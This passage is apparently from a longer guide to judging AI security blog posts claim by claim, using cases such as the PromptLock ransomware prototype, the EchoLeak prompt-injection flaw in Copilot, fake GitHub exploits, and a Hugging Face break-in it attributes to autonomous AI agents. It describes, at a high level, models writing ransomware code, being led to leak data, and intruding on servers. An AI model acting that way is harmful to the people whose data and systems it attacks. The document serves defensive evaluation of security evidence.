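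The survey relied on statements from 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered an attack. Victims can often tell whether somebody misused their AI systems, but are much less able to tell what tools the attacker used. Even Hugging Face, with detailed logs, guessed wrongly about the model behind its break-in. Respondents in France reported that attackers had used AI in only 1% of attacks, compared with 40% across all nine countries. Criminals may treat France differently, but a gap this large could also mean respondents were guessing.

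### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan.

The PromptLock ransomware contained fixed prompts for a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, instead of the ready-made commands found in ordinary ransomware. The model wrote short programs in response, and PromptLock ran them to list and inspect the victim's files, copy selected data out and encrypt files.

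The samples turned out to be a research prototype called "Ransomware 3.0". Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that the confusion arose because the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal.

ESET was right about most of what it could observe. It described how PromptLock worked and published digital fingerprints of seven samples, so other analysts could look for the same files. (Anthropic published nothing comparable on the GTG-1002 campaign.) ESET also said it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks, and its press release of 27 August called the program a proof of concept. ThaiCERT's notice *PromptLock* (2025) repeated that caution the next day.

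ESET didn't know who had made the program or why, and a file seldom contains that information. Whoever uploaded a sample to VirusTotal could be a criminal, a victim, a researcher or a student. ESET's headline claim was therefore safer as a statement about what software could do than about what criminals were doing. ESET mixed the two in its report by warning about malicious use of AI tools.

On 3 September ESET added a dated update at the top of its post, saying that the NYU team had contacted it. ESET kept its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if a prototype that nobody used against a victim counts as ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* calls the program "not actual malware", which suggests a narrower definition. It also says that ESET learned the truth two days after the announcement, but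 ESET's update came about a week after the announcement.

Some of the coverage introduced new errors. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* corrected the story but wrongly reported that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", meaning in real attacks. ThaiCERT described PromptLock as using prompt injection, in which an outsider's text overrides the instructions a model was given. But PromptLock's developers wrote the prompts themselves, and the model followed them.

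### Harmful code and invented reports

People who want to check a reported flaw often download a proof of concept from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sometimes the code attacks the person who runs it. In *Beyond the Surface* (2022), El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya studied how often this happens.

The first version of their preprint, from October 2022, covered 47,313 repositories (collections of code) with exploits for flaws from 2017 to 2021. The researchers classed 4,893, or 10.3%, as malicious. One supposed exploit for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, contained a disguised script that downloaded malware.

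The researchers revised and retitled the preprint in June 2023, so the 10.3% comes from a superseded draft. The figure also depends on how they recognised malicious code. They looked for files that antivirus programs flagged, internet addresses on public blocklists and disguised commands. According to HKCERT's *Thousands of GitHub repositories deliver fake PoC exploits with malware*, they found malicious program files in 1,398 repositories. They must have counted the other 3,495, or 71% of the total, because of other signs. Some of these signs can be innocent, since an exploit may contain disguised commands because the attack needs them. Researchers would have to read or run the code to be sure, as they did in the study of agent skills.

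News sites misreported the finding within days. Tech Newsday's headline, *Researchers discover over 47,300 GitHub repositories offering fake PoC exploits* (2022), gave the whole sample as the number of fakes, nearly ten times too many. SC Media's *Fraudulent PoC exploits prevalent on GitHub*, which credits another news site, misstated the 10.3% share as "odds" of infection "up to 10.3% higher" than those of getting a genuine exploit. Read literally, that would mean most of the repositories were malicious.

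The sample predates most attacks on chatbots and agents, so it gives no rate for code that demonstrates those attacks, but the danger is the same. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) warn in *SecurePoC* that nobody guarantees that public exploit code comes from a trustworthy source or does what it should. Anyone who tests such code should use an isolated machine with no real passwords or private files, and watch what the code tries to contact.

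Language models have also made it easier to invent a flaw. A model can write a professional-looking vulnerability report, with a severity score and a suggested fix, about code that doesn't exist. The person who sends the report may believe it, just as a programmer may believe that a package name made up by a model is real.

False reports of software flaws can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they waste the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month, of which two describe real flaws, and each takes three hours to check. The maintainers spend 120 hours a month on reports, 114 of them on false ones. If they start skimming reports to save time, they may miss the two real flaws.

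### Silent edits and dead links

A blog's owner can change a post without telling readers. The edit may be an honest improvement, but anyone who quoted the old text can no longer show that it was there. An edit can also make a prediction look better, or a discovery look earlier, than it was. The date on a page can mislead in the same way. The EchoLeak write-up, for example, now carries a date before the flaw became public.

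A good correction lets readers see both what the publisher first reported and what it learned later. ESET dated its update and left the original announcement below it. Infosecurity Magazine added a section headed "Update" to *First AI-Powered Ransomware* about the program's university origin.

Pages also disappear. Kamei and colleagues checked the web addresses of grey literature cited in software engineering reviews from 2011 to 2018, and 49% no longer worked. If the links were five years old on average, about 13% of the remaining links failed each year. The rate for AI security could be higher, because companies in the field often merge or redesign their sites, or lower, because more recent authors may be better at saving copies.

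When a link is dead, the owner may have moved the document, or the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, may have a copy. When MIT Sloan removed the ransomware paper, Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* pointed readers to the archived version. Without an archived copy, readers couldn't have compared the 2,811 attacks with the table of ten groups. Readers can also find unannounced edits by comparing an archived copy with the current page.

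Losing a source matters more if nobody examined it closely beforehand. Kamei and colleagues found that only seven of the 126 reviews that used grey literature applied extra criteria to judge its quality. Readers can't check much of the material used in the other 119, and the reviewers may never have checked it either.

### The cost of waiting for review

Despite these failures, it would be a mistake to ignore every source without peer review. Reviewed papers also contain weak results, and they can appear much later than blog posts. A reviewed paper on invented package names appeared about two years after the first blog post about them, which attackers could have used in the meantime.

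Attackers commonly get into companies through unpatched flaws. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that exploited vulnerabilities were the root cause of 18% of ransomware attacks. They had been the most common cause in each of the previous three years. The survey covers flaws in all kinds of software, and the 18% doesn't separate flaws the victim could have known about from flaws nobody had reported.

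An invented example shows how to weigh the two risks. A company reads a blog post about a flaw that would let outsiders steal data through its AI assistant by email, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the post is right. Switching off the assistant's email access would cost £2,000 in lost work. The company could instead wait nine months for a reviewed paper. If the flaw is real, there is a 10% chance that somebody exploits it in that time, at a cost of £200,000, so the expected loss is £20,000. The company could also spend £200 on a one-day test and switch off access only if the attack works.

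| Choice | Cost if the post is wrong | Expected cost if it is right | Overall expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off access now | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Wait nine months | £0 | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| Test for a day, then decide | £200 | £2,274 | £822 |

Waiting is the most expensive choice here, even though it costs nothing if the post is wrong. Switching off access at once is cheaper than waiting if the company thinks the post has more than a 10% chance of being right (£2,000 ÷ £20,000). So a source that is probably wrong can still justify a cheap precaution. But replacing the whole assistant for £50,000 would cost more than the expected loss even if the company were certain that the flaw was real.

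Testing first is the best choice in the table only because the example assumes the test is always right. But an attack that works 10% of the time will fail five tries in a row 59% of the time. If the company took five failures as proof of safety, the expected cost of testing first would rise to about £4,000, twice the cost of switching off access immediately.

The opposite approach suits statistics such as the 80% claim. A company loses very little by waiting six months to see whether critics discredit the number, because the number doesn't identify a flaw that anyone could fix. Beaumont argues that evidence from real ransomware incidents points to stolen passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. A company that spent its budget on defences against AI-driven ransomware in response to the 80% claim might have less money left to fix those problems.

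## How to appraise a blog post claim by claim

Software engineering researchers have argued for years about whether blog posts can count as evidence, and some have written checklists for judging posts. These checklists are a useful start for a reader of AI security posts, but they are meant for judging a whole document, and one post can contain both well-supported claims and guesses.

### Whether reviews should admit blogs

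Garousi and colleagues would admit a blog post to a systematic review if it passes a quality check. They argue that a review limited to published papers can miss what practitioners know. For example, they say a review of when to automate software testing would have lost much of test engineers' expertise without blogs and white papers. Their check has 20 questions, each worth up to one point, and they suggest a review team could set the threshold at 10.

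Kitchenham and colleagues reply that a systematic review exists to combine studies, and that blog posts seldom report studies. They note that in the review of test automation, every source with empirical evidence came from the formal literature. They also tried to open the 46 web articles and white papers that the review cited. In May 2021, about five years after the review came out, only 19 of the addresses still worked. They recovered another 15 documents, nearly all from the Wayback Machine, but the other 12 (26%) were gone, so nobody can fully check the review any more.

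They also object to counting the posts that make a claim, because the number may mean very little. Bloggers often don't cite their sources, so when the review of test automation found similar graphs in two places, a reader couldn't tell whether they were one piece of evidence or two. The articles that repeated the 80% ransomware figure are an example from security.

Kitchenham and colleagues would therefore treat posts like interviews: researchers would survey a set of blogs, report the results separately and compare them with a review of proper studies. If the two disagree, researchers should prefer the review but look for a reason. A topic that only the blogs mention probably deserves a study. A single post could enter a review as a study only if it describes a well-conducted one that nobody has formally published and that will probably stay available.

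The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Kitchenham and colleagues call the 20 questions a good contribution to the discussion of how to assess blogs, and Garousi and colleagues don't want every review to include grey literature. They mainly disagree about whether a high enough score on those questions makes a post fit to combine with studies.

For AI security, Kitchenham and colleagues are right that different kinds of evidence should not be combined. A screenshot and a test of 20 models, for example, are not comparable, and scoring them doesn't change that. Their rule for admitting a post suits questions that only a study can answer, such as how well a defence works, but the only demonstration that an attack is possible may be on a blog. Their preference for reviews over blog posts is also less safe in this field, because a review can be older than the product version that the blogger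 attacked.

### What researchers look for in a post

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging blogs. Rainer and Williams (2020), in *Practitioner–generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research*, analysed a 2018 survey of people on the programme committees of two conferences, which 44 of the 138 people invited completed. They excluded one respondent who seemed to have misread the questions. The others rated the credibility of blog posts in general at a median of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and none gave a 5. Several people wrote that it depends.

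The respondents also rated nine criteria for judging a post. Empirical data and sound reasoning scored highest, each with about 80% of the possible points, but clear writing, a description of the method and professional experience were close behind. With so few respondents, the order could easily be due to chance. Respondents who thought well of blogs tended to value reasoning, while those who thought badly of them tended to want data. One sceptic wrote, "If we start trusting blogs, we might as well stop doing scientific research".

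Rainer and Williams noticed that the survey respondents often wrote like bloggers, stating opinions without reasons or references. Some also admitted that they hardly read blogs. This suggests that a survey of experts is weak evidence about which posts to trust.

A smaller survey, *Assessing the Credibility of Grey Literature* (Kamei, Wiese and colleagues, 2022), got 34 valid responses from Brazilian software engineering researchers. Their main criterion for credibility was whether a renowned source had produced or cited the document. The 80% ransomware paper would have passed easily, since it came from MIT Sloan and news sites cited it.

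*Extending a corpus for assessing the credibility of software practitioner blog articles* (Williams and Shardlow, 2022) distinguishes actual from perceived credibility. Actual credibility depends on whether the facts check out. Perceived credibility is the impression a reader forms from the source, the content and how the author presents it. Surveys of researchers measure what shapes perceived credibility, but someone deciding whether to switch off an AI assistant needs to know the actual credibility.

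Even perceived credibility is hard to measure. Williams and Shardlow had three students read 234 posts by Joel Spolsky, a well-known software entrepreneur, and say whether each was credible. All three agreed on 71% of the posts, but they rejected so few that three people answering at random, each saying "not credible" at the students' overall rate, would have agreed on about 69%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.06.

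The same imbalance affects attempts to automate the judgement. Williams and Shardlow trained a program to predict the students' majority verdict from labels on individual sentences, and report an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines how many of the right posts a program finds with how many of its answers are correct. Because the majority called 222 of the 234 posts credible, a program that called every post credible would score about 92% on the version of F1 they used. A tool that grades posts automatically should beat that kind of baseline before anyone relies on it.

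### The 20 questions

Garousi and colleagues group their questions under eight criteria:

| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4 | A reputable publisher, an author at a reputable organisation, other work in the field, relevant expertise |
| Methodology | 6 | A clear aim, a stated method, good references, stated limits, a specific question, a particular population or case |
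| Objectivity | 4 | Balance, objective statements, no vested interest, conclusions that the data support |
| Date | 1 | A clearly stated date |
| Related sources | 1 | Links to the main sources on the subject, or discussion of them |
| Novelty | 2 | A unique contribution, and support for or against a current position |
| Impact | 1 | Citations, links, shares, comments and views, combined into one figure |
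| Outlet | 1 | A full point for books, theses and white papers, half for news articles and videos, none for blogs |

Under this scheme, a post loses one point out of 20 for being a blog. As an example, Garousi and colleagues scored five sources on test automation. A blog post scored 13 and an undergraduate thesis 12, although the thesis got the full point for its outlet and the post got none. The post lacked a clear date, references and stated limits, but its author had written about the field before and had something new to contribute. The checklist is therefore much fairer to blogs than the tiers of control alone.

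The worked example also shows how lenient a scorer can be. All five sources got the full point for having no vested interest, including a guide to choosing what to automate by Galmont Consulting, which presumably sells advice on this. One document got the full point for links from other websites, the best-known part of the impact score, with only two links. Garousi and colleagues warn that spam can inflate the number of comments on a post.

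None of the 20 questions covers whether anyone else has reproduced the result, which is the most serious omission for security. A post can score the same whether ten independent testers have reproduced its attack or nobody else has tried. Vendor confirmation doesn't add to the score either, except perhaps indirectly, as evidence of the author's expertise.

Rainer and Williams's preliminary checklist is longer, with 61 numbered items, and was written specifically for blogs. It covers the reader's own assumptions, the author, the content and how the author investigated the subject. One item is whether the post gives a minimal, complete and verifiable example, meaning the smallest piece of code that lets another person reproduce the problem. This is close to what a security reader needs, but no item covers whether anyone else has reproduced the problem.

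Rainer and Williams give no scores or pass mark, arguing that it is too early to set a standard for such a complex type of evidence. Their caution looks sensible when the 20 questions are applied to two documents whose later history is known.

### Scoring EchoLeak and the 80% paper

One document is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' write-up of a flaw that Microsoft confirmed and fixed. The other is the paper on AI-driven ransomware that MIT Sloan withdrew. The table covers 13 of the 20 questions and gives half a point for "partly". The other seven questions could only add points.

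| Question | EchoLeak write-up | 80% ransomware paper |
|---|---|---|
| Author at a reputable organisation | 1: a security company's research team | 1: MIT Sloan |
| Relevant expertise | 1: Microsoft confirmed the team's finding | 1: the lead author directs a cybersecurity programme |
| Clear aim | 1 | 1 |
| Stated method | 1: explains how the attack's steps fit together | 0.5: lists groups and attacks but doesn't define "AI-enabled" |
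| Specific question | 1 | 1 |
| Particular population or case | 1: Microsoft 365 Copilot | 1: ransomware in 2023 and 2024 |
| No vested interest | 0: the company sells protection | 0: two authors work for a vendor |
| Conclusions supported by data | 0.5: yes for Copilot, no for other products | 0 |
| Clearly stated date | 1 | 1 |
| Unique contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Supports or opposes a current position | 1 | 1 |
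| Impact | 1: wide news coverage | 1: wide news coverage |
| Outlet | 0: blog | 1: closest to a white paper |
| Total out of 13 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Both documents have the same score and pass the example threshold of 10 with seven questions still unscored. Another scorer might well differ by a point or two, for example by not counting a working paper as a white paper. But the ransomware paper would probably gain at least as much from the remaining questions, since Siegel had already published on AI and cybersecurity and the paper cites a US government agency.

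The checklist did reveal some real problems. Both documents lost a point for vested interest, and the checklist showed that the ransomware paper lacked a clear method. A reader who considered each low score would have been suspicious of the paper.

The total hides these warnings because points gained on one criterion offset points missed on another. The ransomware paper lost one point because its main number was wrong, then regained it for being a white paper. It loses that point only if the scorer checks the sums. A reader who trusted the paper in the summer of 2025 would have given it 11.5, one point more than the EchoLeak write-up.

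Some of the points also reward the wrong thing:

- The EchoLeak page gets full marks for a clear date, although the date is 11 days before the flaw became public.
- The ransomware paper gets a point for impact partly because of articles such as Sivesind's, which repeated the figure without checking it.
- It would probably get another for authoritative references, although, as Gooding noted, the government advisories it cites as evidence don't mention AI.
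- It keeps every point after its withdrawal, because no question covers withdrawals.

Garousi and colleagues say that no single checklist suits every type of grey literature and that reviewers should adapt theirs. Adding a question on replication would help a little, but it would count for only one point in 21, so a post could still score well without replication. A reader of security posts needs to judge each claim separately, so that the author's famous employer doesn't make up for a figure that lacks a denominator.

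### A procedure for security posts

The procedure below draws on both checklists, the objections of Kitchenham and colleagues, and cases such as EchoLeak. No study has measured whether two readers who follow it would reach the same verdicts, or how often those verdicts would be right.

1. Archive the page, and copy out the exact words of each claim that matters.
2. Sort the claims into five types: existence, generality, prevalence, cause and remedy.
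3. Find the first-hand source for each one.
4. Record the product, the model version and the date of the test.
5. Look for confirmation from somebody who has no stake in the claim or would prefer it to be false.
6. Ask for the denominator of every number.
7. Rerun the attack, if that is lawful and still possible.
8. Write a conclusion no stronger than the evidence for that claim.

A claim about cause is that one thing produced another, for example that a planted sentence made an assistant leak a file. A claim about remedy is that some change or product stops the attack. Each type has its own minimum evidence. (The figures in the last column are invented.)

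| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A record of the test on a named system and date, a control without the attacker's text, and either the vendor's confirmation or a successful rerun by an outsider | "The attack worked on this product in January" |
| Generality | The same attack on several systems chosen beforehand, with all failures reported | "It worked on six of the nine models tested" |
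| Prevalence | A rule for what counts as a case, a denominator, and a sample that nobody chose because it contained attacks | "A scan found it on 12 of 5,000 servers" |
| Cause | A comparison in which only the supposed cause differs, or logs that trace the result back to it | "The planted text caused the leak in this test" |
| Remedy | Success rates with and without the remedy, an attacker who knows about it, and the share of ordinary tasks still completed | "It cut the success rate from 40% to 10% in this test" |

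A vendor's confirmation can partly replace a published control. A post that falls short of the minimum may still be true and may justify a precaution that takes little effort, but the reader shouldn't repeat its claim as an established fact.

### Splitting claims and finding their source

One sentence often contains two claims. Siegel and colleagues write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which is a claim about prevalence (80%) and a claim about cause ("drives"). They would have needed to know which attacks involved AI to support the first, and also to have reason to think those attacks would not have happened, or would have gone differently, without AI to support the second. A count of attacks by groups that had supposedly used AI can't establish either claim.

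The EchoLeak write-up is easier to split into separate claims. The claim that an outsider could take data from Copilot is about existence, and the evidence for it is good. Ravia also writes that the technique "may have other manifestations" in other chatbots and agents that look up documents before they answer. This claim is about generality, and Ravia appropriately hedges it with "may".

The word "first" in the write-up's title has to be checked separately, because no test of a product can support it. Whether an attack is the first of its kind depends on what everyone else has found, including people who never published. Infosecurity Magazine opened its story with "In a world first" and only later attributed the claim to the researchers. SiliconANGLE used the safer phrase "first known".

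Tracing a claim to its source often takes several steps. For example, the Pixel Envy post *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a news story in The Register and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who in turn points to the records of companies that respond to break-ins. Those records are the first-hand evidence. A reader who has only the blog post knows what Beaumont thinks the records contain but hasn't seen the figures. His view still has some value because he does this work himself.

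Beaumont's post deserves the same scrutiny as the paper he criticised. He writes that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", which amounts to claiming that its prevalence is roughly zero. Like the paper's claim, his has no published denominator.

An AI summary of web pages is not independent evidence about a claim. Techzine reported, among the objections to the ransomware paper, that Google's AI Overview had found no evidence for the 80% figure. That answer happened to be reasonable, but it may have been based on the same critics' posts, and at another time the summary might have repeated the figure.

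Readers can also pick the wrong source by favoring formal publication. The outside case study of EchoLeak has now appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, as *EchoLeak*. Garousi and colleagues describe a review team that treated the reviewed paper as the main source when a grey document covered the same study. That is often sensible, but for EchoLeak it would put two people who did not discover the flaw ahead of the team that did. Ravia also mentions that Aim Labs sent Microsoft several versions of the attack, which only Aim Labs and Microsoft could describe.

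### Versions and dates

For software that runs on a company's servers, the date of the test matters more than the publication date. Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, and the service could have changed many times before the details came out in June. A reader who writes "Copilot leaks data" in July is treating the January finding as current. It would be accurate to write "Copilot could leak data in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed this route."

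If a post doesn't give the version, an email to the author may be enough to get it. Garousi and colleagues mention reviewers who wrote to authors, or even telephoned them, because grey documents often leave out details the authors still remember. It is best to archive the page before sending the email, in case the author edits it afterwards.

### Who confirms the claim

To judge how strongly a confirmation supports a claim, a reader can ask how likely the confirmation would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a reported flaw is real. The vendor prefers to stay quiet, so it confirms only 30% of real flaws, but it confirms just 1% of false ones. If it confirms this flaw, the probability that the flaw is real rises to 93%.

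Suppose instead that a news site picks up the report, and that it repeats 80% of true reports and 60% of false ones. The probability that the report is true rises only from 30% to 36%. If five more sites copy the first, it stays at 36%, because copies add no information. The vendor's silence would also be weak evidence against the report, lowering the probability from 30% to 23%. So confirmation from a reluctant party can settle a question that even extensive coverage leaves open, but the lack of confirmation is a poor reason to dismiss a post.

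Microsoft has confirmed the EchoLeak flaw. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the company's notice, and Microsoft also added the flaw to its monthly list of fixes for June 2025.

But a company can be more credible on one claim than on another. Microsoft confirmed the flaw against its own interest, but it had an interest in reporting that nobody had used the flaw against customers, so its word counts for less on the second claim.

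The Hacker News wrote that there was "no evidence" of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* stated in its headline that "there was no data breach", and attributed this to Microsoft only in the body text. If a victim were later found, The Hacker News' statement would still be true of what was known at the time, but the headline would be false. The best wording attributes the claim to its source, as in "Microsoft reported that it had found no misuse".

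### Denominators, reruns and records

Before asking whether a percentage is plausible, a reader should check that the document is internally consistent. In the ransomware paper, the text lists 155 attacks by the group ALPHV and 189 by BlackBasta, but the table beside it reverses the two figures. One passage gives 80.83% as the share for 2024, and the next gives it as the share for 2023 and 2024 combined. A reader can find both inconsistencies without knowing anything about ransomware, and although neither changes the total much, they suggest that nobody had checked the numbers carefully.

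The right denominator depends on the claim. For a success rate, it is all attempts. For generality, it is all systems tested. For prevalence, it is all the attacks, web pages or users that the sample is meant to represent. A post that gives only a numerator, such as "we found 4,000 dangerous skills", is evidence only that such skills exist.

Rerunning the attack is the most direct way to check that a flaw exists, but readers should test only systems they own or have permission to test. Many countries' laws forbid unauthorised access to computers, and curiosity is usually no defence. A cautious reader uses a test account, invented data and their own address, so that a successful attack steals nothing real. The rerun also needs a control and a record of every failure. Once a vendor has fixed the flaw, a rerun tests the fix rather than the original claim.

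Good records let someone else repeat the check. Garousi and colleagues recommend storing the exact passage behind each piece of information, because without it their own colleagues had trouble finding where the data came from. For a blog post, the record should include the sentence, its URL, the access date and an archived copy. Kitchenham and colleagues caution that archiving can conflict with copyright, and that some people reasonably want to remove what they once wrote. Keeping a private copy for checking raises fewer problems than republishing the text.

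### A trial on a post from July 2026

Hugging Face's first notice about the break-in to its servers, dated 16 July 2026, is a good test case because much better evidence came out within weeks. A reader that day could have separated three claims: that an intruder had got in, that it was an autonomous system of AI agents, and that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

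The break-in is an existence claim. Hugging Face's notice is a first-hand source, and a company that stores other people's models and data has strong reason not to invent a break-in. A reader following the procedure would accept the claim at once, worded as "Hugging Face reports that an intruder got into its servers". Rerunning the attack to check the claim was not an option, because it would have meant breaking in again.

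The other two claims concern cause. The company recorded more than 17,000 events in this one incident. That volume is consistent with AI agents, but ordinary automated programs can also produce thousands of events. No outsider had yet confirmed the explanation, so a reader following the procedure could write only "Hugging Face attributes the attack to AI agents". The reader would record the type of model as unknown, since the company was still guessing.

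OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, despite having a strong reason to deny it. This confirmed that the break-in was real and that AI agents had carried it out. Both guesses about the model were wrong. A reader following the procedure would therefore have been right to accept the break-in and withhold judgment on the model, but slower than necessary to accept that agents were involved. During those five days, a company running similar servers could still have taken simple precautions against automated attacks without deciding who or what was behind this one.

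The notice is no help with generality or prevalence, however dramatic the incident was, because it describes a single break-in.

This trial is much easier than real use because the outcome was already known, which makes it tempting to choose verdicts that fit. A fair test would give perhaps 40 new posts to several readers, who would independently record a verdict on every claim. Researchers would then measure how often the readers agreed beyond chance, and check a year later which accepted claims had failed and which rejected ones had proved true. They should also give the same posts to readers who use only the 20 questions, since a longer procedure is worth the effort only if it leads to fewer mistakes.
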